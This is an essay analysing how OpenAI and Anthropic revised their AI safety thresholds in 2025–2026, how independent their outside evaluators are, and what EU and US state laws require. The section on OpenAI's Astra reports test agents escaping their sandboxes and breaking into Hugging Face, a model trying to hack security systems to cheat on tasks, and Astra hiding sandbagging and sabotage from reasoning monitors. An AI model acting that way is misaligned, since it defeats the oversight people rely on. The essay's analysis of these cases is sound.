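OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as a possible source of severe harm, alongside weapons and hacking. The company removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025, a day before releasing its models o3 and o4-mini. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy in order to be included. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

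OpenAI didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Because it published the criteria and the removal together, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision or the company wrote them to fit it. The old category had also begun to matter commercially, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5, released that February, as "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which it allowed a release.

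*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports both criticism of the change and support for it. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them. But a safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. That argument is better than most because it would hold whichever model came next.

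Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI could now release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium. This loosened the policy less than it appears, because the old rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards and the new one measures the model's capability before them. OpenAI more clearly loosened the policy by dropping the requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are versions with extra training for a particular use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by doing so, but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

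### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that it had not applied to any earlier model. Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote defining which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee working for a foreign government. The new one extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic's security therefore no longer had to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights.

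This change left the capability threshold the same but made the required safeguards easier to provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not have met the old standard, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or break that commitment. It is not publicly known whether the company could have met it.

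Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It said the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. These people were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters for almost any request, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated AI research, Anthropic said the danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

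The argument about weapons has a gap, because a single employee could post the weights online and give everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that this is unlikely. But because it cited no new finding and could have made the same argument a year earlier, this change is the hardest of them all to explain as a result of learning.

The company also made a costly decision that month by applying the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company interested only in saving money would have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

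### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The main changes went in different directions:

| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promised not to | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards | Loosened |
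| Safeguards for the most capable models | Requirements for Anthropic, mostly still undefined | The most demanding are recommendations for the whole industry | No longer binding |
| Safety goals | Not in a public roadmap | Public, with target dates | New but not binding |
| Reports on risk | Tied to capability thresholds | Every three to six months, covering all released models | Tightened |
| Outside review of those reports | Experts gave input | Compulsory if a report covers an extremely capable model and has major redactions | Tightened in a narrow case |

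Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it said its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, it cited a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it said no company could put in place some of the safeguards it expected to need on its own. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

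Anthropic noted that it could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, and rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. That candour counts in its favour. But its reasons for withdrawing the general promise combine evidence about danger, that a test can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, with evidence that the promise would be very expensive to keep. A company that drops a promise because of the expense is acting in its own interest, even if it is honest about it. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and it withdrew the general promise when the next level looked much harder.

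Anthropic's critics objected most to the new conditions. One of the people who devised such policies with METR in 2023 defended the revision in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and recalled that an original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A LessWrong commenter on the post remembered Anthropic employees saying that the company would revise the policy as it learned, but not that it would follow the policy only if competitors did the same. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

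Anthropic has also removed a lower threshold for AI research from its policy, which in 2025 applied to a model that could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic warned that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. The current threshold is a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

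Anthropic kept the main consequence of crossing the old threshold, even though the change looks like an attempt to keep a model from crossing it. The old threshold would have required Anthropic, once a model crossed it, to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic had already begun publishing such explanations voluntarily, and it now has to include them in its regular Risk Reports. If it had changed the threshold to avoid this work, it would have dropped the reports too.

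### Two thresholds reworded in 2026

In May 2026, shortly before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February wording described a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon's potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

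*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that the new version covers only models that replace scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help. That is a fair criticism of half of the change. The other half lowers the amount of harm required, so a model could now cross the threshold by enabling a weapon that the February wording would not have covered. A company concerned only with avoiding the threshold would have had no reason to lower that requirement.

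The July 2026 revision of the AI research threshold is harder to judge. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, and that AI tools brought it back to the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress without making it faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because it wanted the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. A steady pace might continue without speeding up.

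That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic made the change on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for its August Risk Report. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. When a measurement is that close to the threshold, small differences in wording can decide the result, but the published figures don't show whether they did here.

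Anthropic announced four months later, on 10 November, that it had met the revised threshold. In its first stock-market filing, on 26 October, it had said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. It based the November announcement on what it expected from future models, so it could have waited for more evidence but chose not to.

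By then, however, the declaration required less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. One of the company's planned safeguards for this threshold is a complete record of its AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour. As of October, the target date for this safeguard was 1 January 2027. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training or deploying a model that crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, whereas the current policy allows it to continue.

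Anthropic has also changed some of its safety goals close to their deadlines. On 5 May 2026, it postponed the first phase of an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements. In October it retired a goal about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles, conceding that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it couldn't meet them. It published its reasons in both cases, but outsiders have little evidence to check them against.

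### Astra

OpenAI's model Astra is the clearest case of a company applying a threshold against its own interests, but the threshold was not the only reason OpenAI slowed Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the weeks before the slowdown. In one of those escapes, which did not involve Astra, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

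| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Described a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
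| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted cyber functions |

OpenAI's definition of Critical stayed the same throughout. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, listed two ways for a model to qualify, and OpenAI listed the same two on 1 September. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

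OpenAI gathered more evidence in between. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

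OpenAI reached this conclusion by interpreting ambiguous wording against its own commercial interest. The results in its announcement came from only a few systems, and it could have argued that these were not "many", or that the attacks did not cover every level of severity.

OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. In August it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, and outsiders helped look for ways around the safeguards. But when it announced on 1 September that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it named no outside body that had to agree.

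The evidence for that judgement was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows that OpenAI's case depends heavily on its other defences, including filters outside the model and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

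OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems without being asked to. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But one of the safeguards is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in all settings.

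OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The company admitted that this would also hinder businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

It is unclear how much of the delay the threshold itself caused. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of cyber concerns, but OpenAI later attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in. The threshold did lead OpenAI to pause other work on Astra and to monitor the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's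 stronger security measures as a whole had brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI still released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning.

Before deciding whether Astra had crossed a threshold, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It then judged the model under the old rules. It does not seem to have published a new version since. It has added safety cases and protections for each stage of development but kept the old thresholds.

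### How well do the two explanations fit?

| Change | Direction | Timing | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Looser | A day before it released o3 | Unclear |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Looser | Eight days before it released Opus 4 | Self-interest |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Looser promises, more reporting | Two weeks after it warned that a threshold was hard to rule out | Both |
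| Anthropic rewords its threshold for new weapons, May 2026 | Mixed | Shortly before it released Mythos 5 | Learning |
| Anthropic rewords its AI research threshold, July 2026 | Looser | A week before the date its Risk Report covered | Unclear |
| OpenAI keeps its cyber threshold, August 2026 | Unchanged | While it was testing Astra | Not mainly self-interest |

The direction of the changes is the best evidence that self-interest played a part. The companies mostly loosened rules that were about to apply to a model, while the thresholds they added or lowered mostly concerned abilities that their models were still far from having, such as helping state weapons programmes. If the companies had changed their rules only because they had learned more, they should sometimes have found that a rule about to apply was too lax. OpenAI did find this with its rules on monitoring and security in the summer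 of 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

The companies also generally didn't give notice before changing their policies. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 is the only clear exception among these cases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule and rely on the change immediately.

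Both companies usually published reasons for their changes, but often without the supporting evidence. When the American cutoff for high blood pressure changed in 2017, critics could read the SPRINT trial and dispute its findings. Critics of Anthropic's July revision could not do the same, because much of the data was private.

Self-interest alone can't explain the costly decisions, such as applying ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that it needed them, or declaring Astra Critical. Thezvi, who takes the companies' policies seriously but no longer literally, expects a pattern that fits both kinds of case. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, thezvi expects the company to act as though the model had crossed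 it.

On that view, the companies' judgement protects the public more than the written thresholds do. Thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release and when, but still wants them to honour even thresholds that seem mistaken. The point of setting a threshold in advance is to bind a company when it is in a hurry to release a model and most likely to find reasons why the threshold shouldn't apply.

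## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their offices to check some of the judgements their own staff make about dangerous models. These evaluators mostly check whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the evidence supports a company's claim about risk. They seldom have a say in setting the threshold.

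### What evaluators judge

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the pace of research at Anthropic, which bears on whether the company has crossed its threshold, a doubling of that pace. Both times, METR examined claims about a threshold Anthropic had chosen.

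An evaluator's independence has a limited effect when the company sets the threshold. METR calculated from the August figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest would have to report that the company was just under it. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 1.5, the same evaluator would have used the same figures to report that the company was well over it.

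OpenAI similarly asks outsiders to test its safety cases, according to a September document that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. They are to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, whether training rewards deception, and whether safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. The Frontier Model Forum also describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's evaluations or claims.

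METR is a partial exception because it devised the approach that many frontier safety policies follow. It therefore influenced the idea of capability thresholds and has an intellectual stake in the approach, though each company chose its own thresholds.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In its early work for AI companies, METR piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and did not yet have formal arrangements or guaranteed access, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

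Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

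A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them published their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Mainly alignment, monitoring and safeguards during training and internal use |
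| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Length | Described as ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Pay | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some, but can't veto conclusions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
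| Explaining redactions | METR can say if its findings depend on redacted evidence | Transluce and Apollo can say how redactions affect their conclusions |
| Conflicts | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company | A protocol covers disclosures and cooling-off periods |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards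 yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An evaluator with a fixed scope can test the claims a company has made, but will have trouble discovering a problem that nobody at the company mentioned. Von Arx made the same point about employees, who "tell you what you're missing."

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes a further limit that Apollo accepted. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours from being published as findings, but it also lets OpenAI hold back something true and awkward by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

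Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The company needs to keep out thieves and spies, but it could also use the screening to turn away critics.

### Redaction and delay

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since it could help attackers or competitors, but readers can lose a lot as a result. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

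Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. The right to publish conclusions is valuable even when evaluators cannot publish the evidence, but readers then have to take those conclusions on trust. They therefore have more reason to care who the evaluators are and what they stand to gain.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. The public may therefore learn nothing from Transluce about unreleased models, for which early warning would be most useful. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

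OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that criminals could use. It is harder to justify when a report finds that a company has overstated the safety of a model it is about to release, because the model could be out before the finding is published. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Transluce's six-week pilot is far from continuous, although Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

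### Who pays the evaluators?

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they assess. METR gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR's work would become more expensive if a company withdrew them.

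Apollo Research generally asks the companies it assesses to pay a market rate. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

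An evaluator paid a fixed fee earns the same whatever it concludes, but it still wants to be hired again. Donations avoid this problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Pooling the money would stop a single company from punishing an evaluator by cutting its pay. It wouldn't help where the companies share an interest, such as the money they would all save if evaluators accepted higher thresholds.

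### AEF-1 and METR's own policy

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a 19-page standard called AEF-1 for outside evaluations. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. Its main rules on conflicts, as Bak-Coleman quotes and describes them, are these:

- The company that provides the system must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (section 2.2).
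- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest (section 2.4), including any shares that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
- A checklist asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists conditions that neither company has fully met. Under these conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property. Evaluators should also have no other significant business with the company, and their funding should be able to survive an unflattering report. In September 2026, the forum also published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including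 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies adopted the conditions, though the conditions would also make it easier for outsiders to catch those organisations doing poor work.

METR's conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. Under the policy's test, METR writes down the full details of a conflict and how the person who has it contributed, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

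This test can catch ties that checklists omit, such as a friendship. Its weakness is that METR has to guess how outsiders would react to its own staff, and people tend to judge themselves leniently. In a survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, guideline authors suspected that industry ties influenced their co-authors much more often than they suspected it of themselves.

### Jobs before and after an evaluation

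Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies ties between AI companies, charities and academics, published a critique of the forum's members in November. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman criticised in December. The main complaint is that AEF-1's question about employment covers only the present. An evaluator who left the company last month, finished consulting for it last week or has received a job offer from it could truthfully answer no.

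Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- **A possible future job.** While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- **A past job.** Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR credits Cunningham in a report that evaluated OpenAI among other companies. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
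- **Past consulting.** Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The job talks are the most serious conflict because the evaluator's future pay could depend on the goodwill of the company being assessed. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures as the source for them. METR's policy deserves credit for this, since the AEF-1 checklist did not require the disclosure, as it should have. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and readers could not check most of the evidence in this report.

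None of the examples shows that anyone changed a finding. Former employees might be harder on a company than other evaluators, because they know where to look or left unhappily. The argument for disclosing a recent job is that readers can't tell whether it made an evaluator easier or harder on the company, and disclosure takes only a sentence in the report.

### Competitors and donors

AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

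Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, but that may not make Goodfire harder on OpenAI, since FDA advisers with ties to a drug maker's competitors were more likely to vote for the drug. Goodfire's tie to OpenAI may matter more. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz it looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker check on the company than a report written for the public.

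Bak-Coleman's broader objection is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. METR bans donations from the companies' employees, but a donor can hold a large stake in a company without working there. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the same billionaires owned shares in oil companies and funded the groups that checked those companies' pollution.

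Other critics worry about the donors' beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement gives high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a reassuring report on the company, while a donor who fears AI might prefer an alarming one. Some donors may both own shares and fear AI, and the two pressures may not cancel out. Bak-Coleman also has views on AI risk, and has described predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims".

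Personal relationships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees are also based. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet the standards for accountants auditing a company. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited, for instance, would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

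### How the rules compare with medicine

Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with conflict rules in medicine and science, which usually say how long a past tie counts:

| Rules | Ties that count | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | For employment, only current jobs | The evaluator discloses conflicts; the company under evaluation can't control the evaluator |
| METR's policy | Any that would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | METR reduces the conflict if possible and discloses what remains |
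| Apollo's policy | A financial interest in the company | The person withdraws from that evaluation |
| *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences | Ties from the previous 48 months | The author discloses them |
| American heart associations, 2025 | Ties from the six months before the panel first meets | The member can discuss the matter but not vote |

The length of the period matters. The *PNAS* rule would probably cover both Cunningham's job at OpenAI and Hewitt's consulting. The heart associations' rule would probably not cover Hewitt's consulting, and might not cover Cunningham's job, because Cunningham had apparently left OpenAI by September 2025, several months before METR's assessment. AEF-1 is laxer than usual because it sets no period, but adopting the one used for America's blood pressure guidelines would not have helped much.

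The heart associations are stricter while a panel is working, and don't let its members take on relevant new ties. Under a similar rule, METR's evaluator would have had to postpone the talks with Anthropic or give up a vote on the findings. Evaluation teams don't usually vote, so the nearest equivalent would be to keep the evaluator from helping write the conclusions.

### Are there enough people without ties?

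The best defence of the current arrangements is that few people without ties to AI companies could do the work. Testing a frontier model requires knowing how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. Many of the people who know this learned it at AI companies or in the small research community around them. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence. METR's website lists only about 25 technical staff, and METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Stricter rules on ties would leave METR with fewer staff, and Gyges already thinks it has too few for the job.

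Evaluators could follow the Institute of Medicine's advice to guideline panels and consult people with ties to a company without letting them control the decision. A former OpenAI employee could explain how the company trains its models while someone else decides what the evidence shows. The shortage of experts is a reason to tolerate some ties, but not to leave them out of a report. It hardly applies to talks about a job with an AI company, which an evaluator can often postpone for a few months.

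Companies could also consider other kinds of evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has had early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A large consultancy such as Accenture depends less on AI donors and has more staff to choose from. But the forum's letter would rule it out if it did other significant business with Anthropic.

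### Who can send the evaluators home?

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's need for future access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. METR still told readers how much of its evidence Anthropic had redacted, although METR already had the right to disclose this.

AI companies can bias evaluations by choosing which evaluators to keep, even if no evaluator softens a finding. Suppose companies work with five strict and five lenient evaluators, and each year drop 30% of the strict ones but only 10% of the lenient ones. If nobody replaces them, the strict share falls from a half to about a third in three years (5 × 0.7³ ≈ 1.7 strict evaluators, against 5 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.6 lenient ones). Conflict disclosures would not reveal this bias, because every remaining evaluator could be honest.

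Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Publication makes a refusal embarrassing, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing a critical report.

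## Who else could set the thresholds, and under what rules?

The law gives bank supervisors their powers, so a bank can't dismiss them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require a company to have thresholds and keep to them, without specifying what those thresholds should be.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

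Signatories to the Code have to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Each company divides each risk into tiers, mainly by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. The company then explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it should not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The Commission can challenge the explanation and fine the company, but the Code doesn't specify what level of capability or risk is too high.

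A public list of risks can still cover a risk that a company has removed from its own policy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but about a year later it had tiers for the same four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, including the closely related risk of harmful manipulation. The company still decides how much manipulation is too much.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. The law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely one must be to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Companies can be fined for breaking their own policies,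 so a company that sets a high threshold has fewer obligations it could be fined for breaking.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise and that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules. California therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A third contributor now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

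New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version that dropped the ban, was much closer to California's law, and was set to take effect in January 2027. "Unreasonable" is as vague as the wording in company policies, but courts would have had the final say on what it meant. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern in several states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law.

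| Rules | What the public authority fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Which four risks to assess, and that tiers must be measurable | Where the tiers lie and what risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | How large a harm counts as catastrophic | The capability thresholds and the tests for them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

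In November 2025, METR published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the European Code and partly on California's law (METR, 2025). METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either and that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". If a document like this did comply, a company could meet the law's requirement to have a threshold without that threshold being safe.

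### A government hazard scale

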